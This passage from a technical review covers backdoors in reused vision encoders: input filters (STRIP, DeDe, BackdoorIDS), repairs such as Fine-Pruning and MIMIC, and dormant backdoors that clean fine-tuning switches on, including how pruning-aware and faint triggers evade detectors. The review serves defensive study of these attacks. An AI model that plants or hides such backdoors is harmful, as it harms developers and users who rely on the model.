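| Clean stop sign, blend 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| Clean stop sign, blend 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Triggered stop sign, blend 1 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Triggered stop sign, blend 2 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.28 |

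The averages are 1.50 and 0.22, so a cutoff of 0.5 would flag only the triggered sign.

Gao and colleagues describe the method as testing whether predictions vary from blend to blend, but the formula measures how uncertain the model is about each blend separately. If the model classified every blend with complete confidence, some as "stop" and others as "warning", the entropy would be zero and STRIP would flag the image even if it were clean.

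The defender has no triggered images for setting the cutoff, so they measure the entropy of clean images and choose an acceptable false-alarm rate. In one CIFAR-10 test, clean images had an average entropy of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. Assuming the entropies follow a bell curve, a false-alarm rate of 1% gave a cutoff of 0.28.

Gao and colleagues tested convolutional networks on digits, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, with 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images per test. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, STRIP missed no triggered images in four of the five tests and 1.85% in the fifth, which used a small square on digits. It also detected a large cartoon blended over the whole image, a kind of trigger Neural Cleanse has trouble with. On traffic signs, ten blends were enough, and the check added 6.1 milliseconds to the 4.6 needed to classify the image.

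Class-specific triggers are harder to catch. Gao and colleagues planted one that worked on seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and they concede that a defender without triggered examples would probably miss it. They also attacked STRIP by training a network to give random answers to blends of triggered images. The trigger still worked 99.95% of the time, and clean and triggered images had similar entropy. But the entropy of clean images had risen above 3, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten classes, so a developer who checked these values would notice something wrong. Abbasi and colleagues warn that triggers computed separately for each image can also get past such filters.

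None of these networks had inherited its backdoor. STRIP needs class probabilities, so a developer would run it on the finished downstream model, whose new head was trained without the trigger. Li and colleagues report that defences applied to the downstream model are often ineffective when the backdoor comes from an encoder trained without labels. The overlap in features could make STRIP less reliable, because a model that represents a triggered image much like a real member of the target class will probably respond similarly when either is blended with other images.

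### Reconstructing the image from its features

When a picture of a cat contains the trigger, an encoder with a backdoor gives it the features of, say, an aeroplane. To look for this mismatch, *DeDe* (Hou, Li and Yao, 2024) leaves the suspect encoder unchanged and trains a second network, a decoder, to reconstruct images from their features.

Features alone leave out too much detail for a good reconstruction, so the decoder also receives a few small patches of the original image. DeDe usually hides 90% of the image during training and 99% in use, so that in use the decoder must rely mostly on the features. The reconstruction of a clean cat image should look roughly like the cat, while that of a triggered one may look something like an aeroplane in the cat's colours, or be unrecognisable. DeDe flags the image if the squared difference between the original and the reconstruction exceeds 1.5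 times the average difference during training.

The method needs no labels or classifier head, so a developer can use it on a feature extractor alone. The decoder's training images can come from another dataset. Training the decoder on 50,000 small images took about 70 minutes on one graphics card.

Hou and colleagues tested three attacks on ResNet-18 encoders and two on CLIP vision transformers. One of the ResNet-18 attacks, DRUPE, is a variant of BadEncoder that makes the features of triggered images hard to distinguish from those of clean images. One CLIP attack uses a visible patch, and the other, BadCLIP, uses a pattern optimized for the encoder. Each table cell gives the share of triggered images flagged, then the share of clean images flagged.

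| Encoder and attack | Half the images triggered | 1% of the images triggered |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, BadEncoder | 93.1% / 6.9% | 92.0% / 8.3% |
| ResNet-18, CTRL | 87.2% / 12.8% | 90.0% / 19.3% |
| ResNet-18, DRUPE | 97.6% / 2.4% | 98.5% / 3.1% |
| CLIP transformer, patch | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| CLIP transformer, BadCLIP | 85.0% / 14.9% | 84.0% / 19.4% |

In every row of the middle column, the share of clean images flagged almost exactly equals the share of triggered images missed. A cutoff fixed in advance would be unlikely to produce that match five times, so the cutoff was probably chosen after seeing the test scores. A developer using the 1.5 rule might get different rates. For CTRL, Hou and colleagues also changed the training procedure and hid only 75% of the image, an adjustment that a developer who doesn't know the attack could not make.

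DeDe is also among the defences that did not reliably stop Jin and colleagues' dormant backdoor.

### Masking the image piece by piece

*BackdoorIDS*, from March 2026, works without a decoder or clean images. It divides the input image into 256 patches, blanks them out one at a time in random order, and records the encoder's features after each step. It uses only the first three quarters of this sequence, because even a clean image's features change abruptly once little of the image is left.

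An intact trigger almost entirely determines the image's features, so masking other patches barely changes them. Once the mask covers enough of the trigger, the backdoor stops working and the features change abruptly to those of the visible object. A clean image's features tend to change gradually as the mask grows.

To find a jump, the method measures the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) among the first five sets of features. It multiplies this average by a constant to get a radius, then groups sets that are linked by steps shorter than the radius. It flags the image if there is more than one group. For example, if the constant is 5 and the first five sets for a triggered image are 0.002 apart on average, the radius is 0.01, and a jump of 0.4 splits the sets into two groups. If the first five sets for a clean image are 0.01 apart on average, the radius is 0.05, so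 sets that drift in steps of 0.02 stay in one group.

In the test sets, 5% of the images were triggered. The tests included DeDe for comparison, with its decoder trained on STL-10, a separate set of photographs. The cells again show the shares of triggered and clean images flagged.

| Encoder and attack | Test images | BackdoorIDS | DeDe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, BadEncoder | House numbers | 95.8% / 17.4% | 89.0% / 18.5% |
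| ResNet-34, DRUPE | Traffic signs | 82.8% / 19.2% | 69.9% / 20.9% |
| CLIP ResNet-50, BadCLIP | ImageNet | 93.1% / 28.4% | 70.2% / 25.3% |
| CLIP transformer, BadCLIP | ImageNet | 95.8% / 25.8% | 55.1% / 28.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 transformer, Liu and Zhang's attack | COCO | 97.0% / 23.8% | 7.0% / 29.7% |

BackdoorIDS caught most triggered images on convolutional encoders, but it also flagged from a sixth to more than a quarter of the clean ones. If every flagged clean image counts as an error, accuracy falls from 79.1% to 65.7% on house numbers, and from 57.5% to 42.5% on ImageNet with the CLIP ResNet-50.

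The missed images are less serious because the trigger does not always work on them. On traffic signs, it worked on only about half of the triggered images that passed the filter, so about 8% of all triggered images both passed the filter and fooled the model.

DeDe did much worse here than in Hou and colleagues' own tests. They had also tried a decoder trained on STL-10, which flagged 97.2% of BadEncoder's triggered images and 2.8% of clean ones. But STL-10 shows mostly the same kinds of object as CIFAR-10, which they had used to train the ResNet encoders. House numbers and traffic signs look quite different, which probably made reconstruction harder. On LLaVA-1.5, a system that describes images in words, DeDe flagged clean images more often than triggered ones.

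Dividing the image into 64 larger patches lowered BackdoorIDS's false alarm rate from 25.8% to 6.7% on the CLIP transformer, but also lowered its detection rate from 95.8% to 86.4%. On the ResNet-18, the same change lowered the false alarm rate only from 17.4% to 12.7%. Heavy JPEG compression made the method fail on the CLIP transformer. BackdoorIDS took 0.03 seconds to check each image on the ResNet-18 and 0.22 seconds on the CLIP ResNet-50.

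### When almost every input is clean

These tests contained far more triggered images than a real system would normally receive. Suppose one input in 100,000 has a trigger, and a filter catches 95% of triggered inputs while wrongly flagging 1% of clean ones. Out of 10 million inputs, 100 are triggered and the filter catches 95 of them. It also flags about 100,000 of the 9,999,900 clean inputs, which is about 1,050 false alarms for each true one. In general,

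false alarms per true alarm = clean inputs per triggered input × false-alarm rate ÷ detection rate

The table applies this to the same filter and to BackdoorIDS at its ResNet-18 rates.

| Share of inputs with a trigger | Filter with 95% detection, 1% false alarms | BackdoorIDS, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| 1 in 20 | 0.2 | 3.4 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.0 | 18 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,053 | about 18,000 |

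If the model has no backdoor, every alarm is false.

Whether a developer can accept false alarms on one input in 100 depends on what the system does after an alarm. They are a minor nuisance if a door camera responds by asking the visitor for an identity card, but dangerous if a car responds by braking.

To produce one false alarm per true alarm, the filter could flag only about one clean input in 105,000. STRIP's method of setting the cutoff cannot reach a rate that low. With the CIFAR-10 figures, even a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would require a cutoff of 0.97 − 3.72 × 0.30 = −0.15, and entropy cannot be negative. The developer could instead set the cutoff from the lowest values measured. In the CIFAR-10 test, the lowest entropy among 2,000 clean images was 0.029, and every triggered image was far below it. But a test with 2,000 clean images and no false alarms is still compatible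 with a true false-alarm rate of about 0.15%, or about 150 false alarms for each true one. Confirming a rate of one in 105,000 would take more than 300,000 clean images with no false alarms.

Combining two filters would help if their mistakes were unrelated. If each caught 95% of triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 1% of clean ones, requiring both to agree would catch about 90% of triggered inputs and reduce false alarms to 11 for every correct one. But both filters may well flag the same unusual but clean image, which would make the improvement smaller.

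## Removing a backdoor from inherited layers

A developer who suspects that copied layers contain a backdoor can discard them, but that gives up the savings from reuse. They can instead repair the layers by changing their weights. A good repair disables the trigger and leaves the network about as accurate as before, but the developer can measure only the accuracy because they don't have the trigger.

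TrojAI's testers did have the triggers, and Reese and colleagues combine both aims in a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) ÷ ASR before × (accuracy after ÷ accuracy before)

If a repair cuts the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, it removes 0.8 of the ASR and keeps 0.9 of the accuracy, so its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For a network that never had a backdoor, the testers set the ASR factor to 1, so only lost accuracy lowers the score. With ten equally common classes, even a perfect repair may score only about 0.9, because a trigger that no longer works can still have an ASR of 10%.

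### Fine-tuning on clean images

Further training on clean images is the simplest repair, and many developers already do it to adapt the layers to a new task. But Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg explain in *Fine-Pruning* (2018) that this training barely changes the neurons that respond to the trigger, because those neurons are almost inactive on clean images.

The learning rate also affects how far the weights move. Suppose a trigger neuron is slightly active on clean images, so one of its weights has a constant gradient of 0.01. After 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001, the weight has moved by 0.1. At a rate of 0.01 it has moved by 1, which is more likely to disable the neuron, but the useful weights also move ten times as far. Developers normally fine-tune at a low rate to protect the useful weights, which also protects the backdoor. Liu and colleagues suggest adding random noise to the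 weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise would erase any backdoor, but fine-tuning would then amount to training from scratch.

Fine-tuning more layers usually helps remove a backdoor, as it did against the latent backdoor and in Pang and colleagues' tests. But Abbasi and colleagues warn that backdoors written directly into the weights can survive both fine-tuning and compression.

### Fine-Pruning

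Liu and colleagues' remedy is to remove the inactive neurons before fine-tuning. In a convolutional layer, removing a neuron means removing a whole channel, the feature map that one filter produces. The method has four steps:

1. Run clean images through the network and record each channel's average activation in the last convolutional layer.
2. Remove the least active channel and measure accuracy on clean images.
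3. Repeat with the next least active channel until accuracy falls below a chosen limit.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean images.

Suppose a network has three channels, A, B and C, and classifies a sign as "speed limit" if B − A + C is positive and as "stop" if it is negative. Channel C responds only to the trigger.

| Image | A | B | C | Result before pruning | Result without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
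| Stop sign | 4 | 1 | 0 | −3 (stop) | −3 (stop) |
| Speed-limit sign | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 (speed limit) | 2 (speed limit) |
| Stop sign with trigger | 4 | 1 | 6 | 3 (speed limit) | −3 (stop) |

With equal numbers of both signs, the average clean activations are 2.5, 2 and 0. The method removes C first, which disables the backdoor without reducing accuracy.

Now suppose the attacker has trained the trigger to act through B, which the network also needs for recognising speed-limit signs.

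| Image | A | B | C | Result without C | Result without B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 4 | 1 | 0 | −3 (stop) | −4 (stop) |
| Speed-limit sign | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 (speed limit) | −1 (stop) |
| Stop sign with trigger | 4 | 10 | 0 | 6 (speed limit) | −4 (stop) |

Removing C has no effect, while removing B disables the backdoor but makes the network classify every sign as a stop sign. A developer who monitors accuracy on clean images would therefore keep B, leaving the backdoor in place. Fine-tuning can now change the weights leading into B, since B is active on clean images, and this may weaken the trigger. But B never reaches 10 on clean images, so fine-tuning on them doesn't train the network's response to that value.

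Liu and colleagues tested the method on a face-recognition network with sunglasses as the trigger, a spoken-digit network with a noise pattern, and a traffic-sign detector with a Post-it note. Pruning alone began to work only after they removed 68% to 82% of the channels in the last convolutional layer, but accuracy on clean inputs was still close to its original level at that point. When they stopped at a 4% loss of accuracy, the attack success rate was 0% for faces, 13% for speech and 35% for signs.

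They then built an attack to withstand pruning by training the backdoor into an already pruned network. Wang and colleagues later used the same technique against transfer learning. On the face network, pruning alone did not stop this attack until clean accuracy had dropped below 23%. The table shows the ASR for both versions.

| Network and attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
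| Faces, ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech, ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Faces, pruning-aware | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech, pruning-aware | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs, pruning-aware | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-Pruning reduced clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points. In the face recognition test, fine-tuning alone completely removed the ordinary backdoor. This is odd because, by Liu and colleagues' own explanation, fine-tuning should leave the trigger neurons unchanged. Perhaps those neurons were slightly active on clean faces, or fine-tuning changed the earlier layers that feed them.

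The traffic-sign attack had no target class, so its success rate is the share of accuracy on clean signs that is lost when the trigger is added. Gu and colleagues' US network trained without the backdoor has a rate of about 9%, and the repaired networks are still well above that.

In all these tests, the attacker had trained the whole network for the defender's own task. A developer who inherits layers would have to rank their channels using images from a different task.

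### Seven repairs compared on encoders

In *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders*, Han, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested repairs on the layers themselves. They planted BadEncoder backdoors in ResNet-18 encoders trained without labels, repaired the encoders with 2,000 clean images, and trained new classifiers on top. The table gives averages over six combinations of encoder and new task. The fidelity values are calculated from those averages using TrojAI's formula.

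| Repair | Clean accuracy | ASR | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 97.7% | |
| Fine-tuning | 68.2% | 17.5% | 0.73 |
| Fine-Pruning | 69.6% | 21.0% | 0.72 |
| Pruning sensitive neurons (ANP) | 69.3% | 32.5% | 0.61 |
| Distillation from a fine-tuned teacher (NAD) | 71.5% | 18.7% | 0.76 |
| Unlearning a trigger found with MOTH | 59.2% | 24.6% | 0.58 |
| Unlearning a trigger found with DECREE | 68.7% | 78.1% | 0.18 |
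| Distillation into a new network (MIMIC) | 76.8% | 8.1% | 0.92 |

Plain fine-tuning worked fairly well against the backdoor but lowered accuracy by eight points, far more than in Liu and colleagues' tests. Pruning before fine-tuning helped little. On house numbers, with an encoder trained on CIFAR-10, the ASR was 63.4% after Fine-Pruning and 33.8% after fine-tuning alone. BadEncoder gives triggered images the features of a real photograph, so its trigger has to act through channels that real photographs also use, as in the second traffic-sign example.

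**Pruning sensitive neurons.** Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), which Wu and Wang introduced in 2021, looks for neurons where a small change to the weights causes many errors on clean images. Suppose a trigger neuron's weighted sum is −0.2 on clean images, so its output is zero. Adding 0.5 to the sum produces an output of 0.3. If the next layer multiplies this by 20, the target class's score rises by 6 on every clean image. Adding 0.5 to an ordinary active neuron with an outgoing weight of 1 changes a score by only 0.5. ANP prunes neurons like the first one, even though their activity on clean images doesn't reveal what they do.

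In Han and colleagues' tests, adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) was unreliable against BadEncoder, leaving attack success rates between 12.4% and 75.9%. It did better against Saha and colleagues' poisoning attack, cutting the average success rate from 50.7% to 13.7%. Han and colleagues had to adapt ANP and most of the other repairs from methods for labelled classifiers, which may have put the adapted methods at a disadvantage.

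**Distillation.** Neural attention distillation (NAD) fine-tunes a copy of the suspect network on clean images and uses this copy as the teacher. It then trains the original network, the student, to bring its attention maps closer to the teacher's. An attention map shows where in the image a layer responds most, and NAD computes it by raising each channel's activation to a power and summing across channels at each position. If the teacher no longer reacts to the trigger, the student should stop reacting too. But Han and colleagues found that their fine-tuned teachers still had some of the backdoor, and NAD's ASR was no lower than that of fine-tuning.

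Their own method, MIMIC, uses the suspect encoder itself as the teacher. The student has the same design but starts from random weights, so it inherits nothing directly. It learns by minimising

loss = feature distance + λ₁ × contrastive loss + λ₂ × attention distance

The first term makes the student's features resemble the teacher's on clean images. The contrastive loss is the usual one for training without labels, as in SimCLR. The last term matches the attention maps, with more weight on layers whose outputs share more information with the final features. On clean images, those are mostly the later layers.

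All three terms use only clean images, but imitation on clean images did not always remove the backdoor. When Han and colleagues dropped the attention term, the student still had an ASR of 69.0%. Attack success fell steadily as they raised the share of pretraining images available for the repair from 1% to 5%.

MIMIC appears to preserve average accuracy only because a gain of about seven points on house numbers offset drops on every other task. Without house numbers, the average drops from 81.5% to 78.6%, which is still a smaller loss than with fine-tuning. The paper also lists the same accuracies, to two decimal places, for repaired clean encoders and repaired backdoored ones on all three tasks. Two separate training runs are unlikely to produce identical figures, so one set is probably a copying error. Jin and colleagues ran MIMIC with a clean reference encoder as the teacher and reduced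 the ASR of their dormant backdoor to below 4%, though the backdoor partly returned after more clean training.

**Unlearning a reconstructed trigger.** If trigger inversion has produced a pattern, the defender can add it to clean images, keep the correct labels, and train the network to ignore it. This directly corrects the neurons that the attacker's trigger activates, provided the pattern activates the same ones. DECREE's patterns apparently did not, since unlearning them left the ASR at 78.1%. Han and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the patterns, partly because DECREE reconstructs only one while the encoder's weights stay fixed. MOTH, which keeps generating new patterns during the repair, removed more of the backdoor but reduced accuracy by 17 points.

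A better reconstruction of the trigger can make unlearning work. Jin and colleagues repaired CLIP models using triggers reconstructed by CLIP-Inspector, which reduced the attack success rate to 2.15%, with 95.07% clean accuracy.

### Combining two networks

Module switching builds a new network from parts of two related ones. Li, Arora and colleagues (2025) argue in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* that a backdoor depends on a path through several layers and that two attackers rarely use the same path, so mixing layers from the two networks should break both paths. In convolutional networks, each part is a convolution and the normalisation step that follows it. A search decides which network supplies each part, mainly by avoiding connected parts from the same source. The method then uses 20 to 50 clean images per class to pick the better of the resulting networks.

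Most of the tests used transformers, but Li and colleagues also tried the method on ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 classifiers for CIFAR-10. Both networks in each pair had a backdoor.

| Pair of backdoors | Network | Average ASR before | Module switching: ASR (accuracy) | Averaging the weights: ASR (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets and BATT | ResNet-18 | 99.1% | 11.8% (94.5%) | 12.0% (96.3%) |
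| BadNets and WaNet | ResNet-18 | 99.2% | 10.6% (94.4%) | 10.6% (96.1%) |
| BadNets and BATT | ResNet-50 | 99.1% | 11.1% (95.6%) | 12.0% (96.6%) |
| BadNets and WaNet | ResNet-50 | 99.2% | 9.9% (96.1%) | 10.2% (96.5%) |

A clean vision transformer scored about 10% on the same measure, so little or nothing of the backdoors remained. But averaging the two networks' weights worked about as well and kept slightly more accuracy. Switching had a clear advantage in some transformer tests. In one, it left an ASR of 18.5%, compared with 39.5% for averaging.

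These results may not extend to inherited backdoors. Li and colleagues started each pair from the same clean pretrained weights and added the backdoors during fine-tuning. Their theoretical analysis treats a simple two-layer network as

output = (S + B) × x

where S comes from the shared pretrained weights and B from each network's own fine-tuning. Switching or averaging changes B and keeps S. If the shared upstream model already had a backdoor, it would be part of S, and both methods would preserve it along with the useful features. A developer would need a second network from a line that split off before the attacker's changes. Anyone who can find that can often find the clean original too.

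### Mitigation in TrojAI

TrojAI added repair to its programme in 2022. Reese and colleagues report these results from an image-classification round in June 2024:

| Method | ASR left | Accuracy, backdoored networks | Accuracy, clean networks | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious images | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

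Only weight pruning repairs the network. A developer who applied it as a precaution to a network with no backdoor would have been left with 51% accuracy. The other two methods come from the research institute SRI and leave the weights as they are. A second network compares each incoming image's activations with those of 300 reference images, then either rejects the image or replaces its activations with corrected ones. (The report's text gives the correction method a fidelity of 0.94, not 0.97.)

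SRI trained that second network on 288 labelled classifiers, half of them backdoored, with up to 20 triggered images from each. Few developers have comparable training data. The method also depends on suitable reference images. In a related test with images from a different domain, the remaining ASR rose from 18% to 29% and clean accuracy fell from 97% to 90%.

Other repairs disrupt the network more drastically before restoring it. Selective amnesia (SEAM) trains the network on clean images with random labels to make it forget both its real task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the real task with a few correctly labeled images. ETF-FT replaces the final layer's weights with fixed, evenly spread ones and fine-tunes all the layers below. This forces those layers to adapt, which ordinary fine-tuning with the original final layer may not do.

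Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is an unsolved problem. The programme's methods reduced the threat, but a defender cannot be certain that a repaired network is clean.

### What a repair costs

In the earlier ResNet-50 example, reuse with stored features took 10,000 forward passes, and training from scratch took about 15.3 million. The next table gives rough estimates of the passes needed for repairs that use 2,000 clean images and 30 rounds of training. As before, a backward pass counts as two forward passes.

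| Repair | Work per image in each round | Total forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 3 | 180,000 |
| Fine-Pruning | 3, plus one pass to rank channels | 182,000 |
| ANP | 6 (find the harmful change, then adjust the pruning) | 360,000 |
| Unlearning | 6 (images with and without the pattern) | 360,000, plus the search for the pattern |
| NAD | 7 (train the teacher, then the student) | 420,000 |
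| MIMIC | 7 (two versions for the student, one for the teacher) | 420,000 or more |

MIMIC's student starts from random weights, so 30 rounds may be too few. The Fine-Pruning total leaves out the accuracy checks, which take little compute if the developer stores the last layer's outputs. Module switching needs no training, but the search took 2.6 hours on an ordinary processor. Li and colleagues can reuse the search result for every network of the same design, and combining two networks then takes 16 seconds.

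Even fine-tuning takes 18 times as much computation as reuse with stored features, and the developer must then recompute those features because the weights have changed. Yet every total in the table is below 3% of the computation needed to train from scratch. Liu and colleagues' repairs finished in minutes, and a company that builds many models on one encoder has to repair it only once.

The lost accuracy and the need for clean images are harder to accept. A developer with only a few hundred images could not supply the 2,000 that Han and colleagues used. On a task like recognizing car models, where Kornblith and colleagues found that pretraining added only 0.6 points of accuracy, a developer who lost even one point to a repair would do better to train a new network, if they had the computing time.

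## Backdoors that stay dormant until fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on clean images usually weakens a backdoor, but since 2022 researchers have built backdoors that fine-tuning activates. The released model classifies triggered images normally. It starts reacting to the trigger once a developer fine-tunes it, without further action by the attacker.

| | Clean images | Triggered images |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | Correct class | Correct class |
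| Same model after clean fine-tuning | Correct class | Target class |

A test of the upstream model can correctly find no active backdoor, but this does not show whether fine-tuning will activate one. Shin and Park (2024) point out in *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* that such a model can pass even if the tester knows the trigger, because adding it to test images does not change the model's predictions. Trigger inversion can miss the backdoor for the same reason.

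The latent backdoor also stays inactive until the developer fine-tunes the model, but the copied layers already give triggered images the features of the target class. A detector that examines features can pick this up.

It may seem odd that clean images can bring out a reaction to a pattern they don't contain. Suppose the trigger activates two neurons, P and Q, which push the target class's score in opposite directions:

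| | Contribution of P | Contribution of Q | Trigger's effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| On release | 6 × 1 = 6 | 7 × (−1) = −7 | −1 |
| After fine-tuning | 6 × 1 = 6 | 7 × (−0.3) = −2.1 | +3.9 |

P outputs zero on clean images, so training on them does not change its outgoing weight. Q is active on clean images too, so its weight can change, and nothing in the clean data keeps the two contributions balanced. But Q's weight could also move to −1.5, which would hide the backdoor more deeply. An attacker therefore needs a way to move the weight in the direction that activates the backdoor, and the published attacks differ mainly in how they do this.

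### From Hibernated Backdoor to Dormant Backdoor

In *Hibernated Backdoor*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a model so that its gradients on clean images carried information about its gradients on poisoned ones. A step of training on clean images then partly has the same effect as a step on poisoned images. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the ASR rose from 0.16% to 98.2% after fine-tuning on 100 clean images. With a ResNet-34, it reached 91.5% to 99.0% on three ten-class tasks. The attacker needed data similar to the victim's, and the model kept its original classes.

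A careful company could fine-tune a copy of the model and test that. Ning and colleagues therefore built a second version that would activate only after fine-tuning on particular data, digits with a white border. Fine-tuning on ordinary digits left the ASR at 0.4%, while fine-tuning on bordered ones raised it to 99.8%. When 40% of the digits had borders, the ASR was only 5%. This version mainly threatens companies that test a model and then ship it to customers who fine-tune it on their own data, because a developer who does the final fine-tuning can test the finished model.

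Shin and Park used a simpler method, closer to the example with P and Q. They planted an ordinary backdoor and then trained only some of the layers to hide it. In a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, the ASR was 97.1% after planting, 0.07% after hiding, and 94.1% after fine-tuning on 5,000 new clean images. The attack was less reliable in other settings: a VGG-16 with a less visible trigger reached only 48.5%, and fine-tuning more layers sometimes left the ASR below 10%. Fine-Pruning left an ASR of about 40% on CIFAR-10 but almost zero on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The models kept their original classes, so the tests do not show what happens when a developer adapts a model to a new task.

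The idea has also spread to language models. *Watch your steps* (2025) describes an attack that fine-tuning activates, with no trigger needed in the user's input. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), the attack was tested only on models with up to 3 billion parameters. The survey also reports that quantisation, which stores weights less precisely to save memory, can activate hidden behaviour.

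Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dormant Backdoor*, claim that the attacker does not need to know the victim's task. They simulated fine-tuning on ImageNet and adjusted a CLIP vision transformer so that the backdoor would appear after fine-tuning. When they adapted the model with LoRA to five other datasets, including flowers, food and pets, the attack success rate rose from below 1% to above 99% on all five. The released model passed seven defences.

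The claim is stronger than the evidence. The target was the first class of each dataset, and datasets of flowers, food and pets are unlikely to have the same first class. Li and colleagues do not explain how an attacker who knew nothing about the new task could have targeted that class. They also report an attack success rate of 96.5% after full fine-tuning, but the baseline figures in that test match those from an easier experiment, in which the attacker had used other classes from the same dataset. None of the networks was convolutional.

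### Poison-then-Hide

The most detailed test on convolutional networks comes from Jin and colleagues, in *Poison-then-Hide*. Their attacker has to expect a certain kind of task and collect some images for it. The attack has three stages:

1. The attacker simulates several fine-tuned models and designs a faint trigger that works on them but not on the original network.
2. The attacker trains the network on the expected task and the backdoor together.
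3. The attacker trains the network to stop reacting to the trigger, then releases it.

Jin and colleagues then took the developer's role and fine-tuned every layer on clean images. The next table compares their attack with the best earlier attack that had a target class. RESISC is a set of satellite and aerial photographs in 45 classes, and the target class is "parking lot".

| Network and new task | ASR on release | ASR after fine-tuning | Best earlier attack after fine-tuning |
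|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, RESISC | 0.01% | 87.1% | 22.4% |
| ResNet-50, lymph-node images | 57.6% | 97.8% | 97.4% |
| ResNet-18, house numbers | 7.2% | 54.1% | 53.8% |
| CLIP transformer, RESISC | 6.1% | 60.4% | 2.1% |
| CLIP transformer, lymph-node images | 12.9% | 73.3% | 59.9% |

The paper gives 64% as both the attack's average attack success rate (ASR) and its average lead over earlier attacks, so the individual results are more useful. On RESISC, the new attack does far better than the earlier ones. On house numbers, it ties with Hibernated Backdoor. On lymph-node images, which have only two classes, the ResNet-50 already had an ASR of 57.6% on release, and two earlier attacks did about as well after fine-tuning.

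The 0.01% on release is also weak evidence of dormancy, because the released ResNet-50 classified only 2.1% of clean RESISC images correctly, about the rate expected from guessing among 45 classes. A network that cannot recognise parking lots may rarely answer "parking lot" whether or not the trigger is present. A better test would freeze the released layers, train a new head on clean images, and then apply the trigger. The main results do not include this test, so they don't show whether the backdoor is already active for a developer who freezes all the released layers.

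The result after fine-tuning is more reliable. The ASR on RESISC varied little over five runs, and the attack also worked when the developer used UC Merced, a separate set of aerial photographs that includes parking lots. In a second comparison there, with ten runs, the ResNet-50's ASR was 85.8%, lower than the 94.1% from the original five runs but still far above the 19.4% of the closest earlier attack.

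### Why the backdoor survives full fine-tuning

Jin and colleagues attribute much of the attack's success to the second stage. Early in that stage, the ASR on RESISC passes 90% while clean accuracy is still around 20%. When they fine-tuned networks saved at various points, those that had become more accurate on the expected task tended to keep more of the backdoor, with a correlation of 0.54. They suggest that a backdoor learned together with the task uses the same features, which fine-tuning tends to preserve because the task depends on them.

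The more accurate networks had also trained for longer, so the correlation does not isolate the effect of accuracy. Accuracy on the task is also not enough for a backdoor to work reliably after fine-tuning. Hibernated Backdoor reached 68% accuracy on RESISC before release, but its ASR after fine-tuning was only 12.3%. The trigger also matters, because fine-tuning largely erased the backdoor when Jin and colleagues replaced their trigger with random noise or a regular wave pattern.

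Hiding the backdoor does not seem to help it return. On house numbers, the ASR after fine-tuning was 59% with the usual penalty for reacting to the trigger and 52% without it. This suggests that the backdoor survives fine-tuning mostly because of how the attacker planted it, and that the third stage only hides it until then. The paper's mathematical appendix gives conditions under which the developer's fine-tuning would end up close enough to the attacker's simulation for the trigger to work. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that it does not explain why clean training strengthens the reaction.

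### Tests of detectors

Jin and colleagues ran three detectors that reconstruct triggers. The table shows how many models each one flagged.

| Detector | Clean | Released | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse, on ResNet-50 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| DECREE, on ResNet-50 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| CLIP-Inspector, on CLIP | Not reported | Not reported | 5 of 5 |

Neural Cleanse flagged only one model, and the real target was not among the five classes it ranked as most suspicious, so it may have flagged the model by chance.

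The trigger worked 87% of the time on fine-tuned models, so dormancy cannot explain why detectors missed the backdoor there. They probably missed it because Neural Cleanse and DECREE look for small patches, while this trigger changes the whole image slightly, by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale. CLIP-Inspector searches for faint changes of this kind. A developer who tests again after fine-tuning therefore also needs a detector suited to the trigger.

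CLIP-Inspector succeeded, but no count of its false alarms on clean CLIP models was reported. In its designers' own tests, it had flagged one of ten clean models. Jindal and colleagues report that it scans 50 classes in under an hour on one graphics processor. A similar search, or FeatureRE, might work on a fine-tuned ResNet-50, but Jin and colleagues tried neither.

DeDe, the filter that reconstructs images from their features, cut the ResNet-50's ASR from 87.1% to 17.7% by rejecting most images, both clean and triggered. It let through only 21% of clean images and, judging by the reported rates, about 18% of triggered ones. Of the triggered images that passed, 95.6% still fooled the model.

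None of these tests compared the weights with a reference copy. Such a comparison would show that the attacker had changed the weights, no matter how well the backdoor was hidden.

### Repairs that clean training undoes

The next table shows the results after Jin and colleagues repaired the RESISC models and then fine-tuned them on clean images. Without repair, the ASR after fine-tuning was 87.1% for the ResNet-50 and 60.4% for CLIP.

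| Repair | Model repaired | ASR after repair | ASR after more clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
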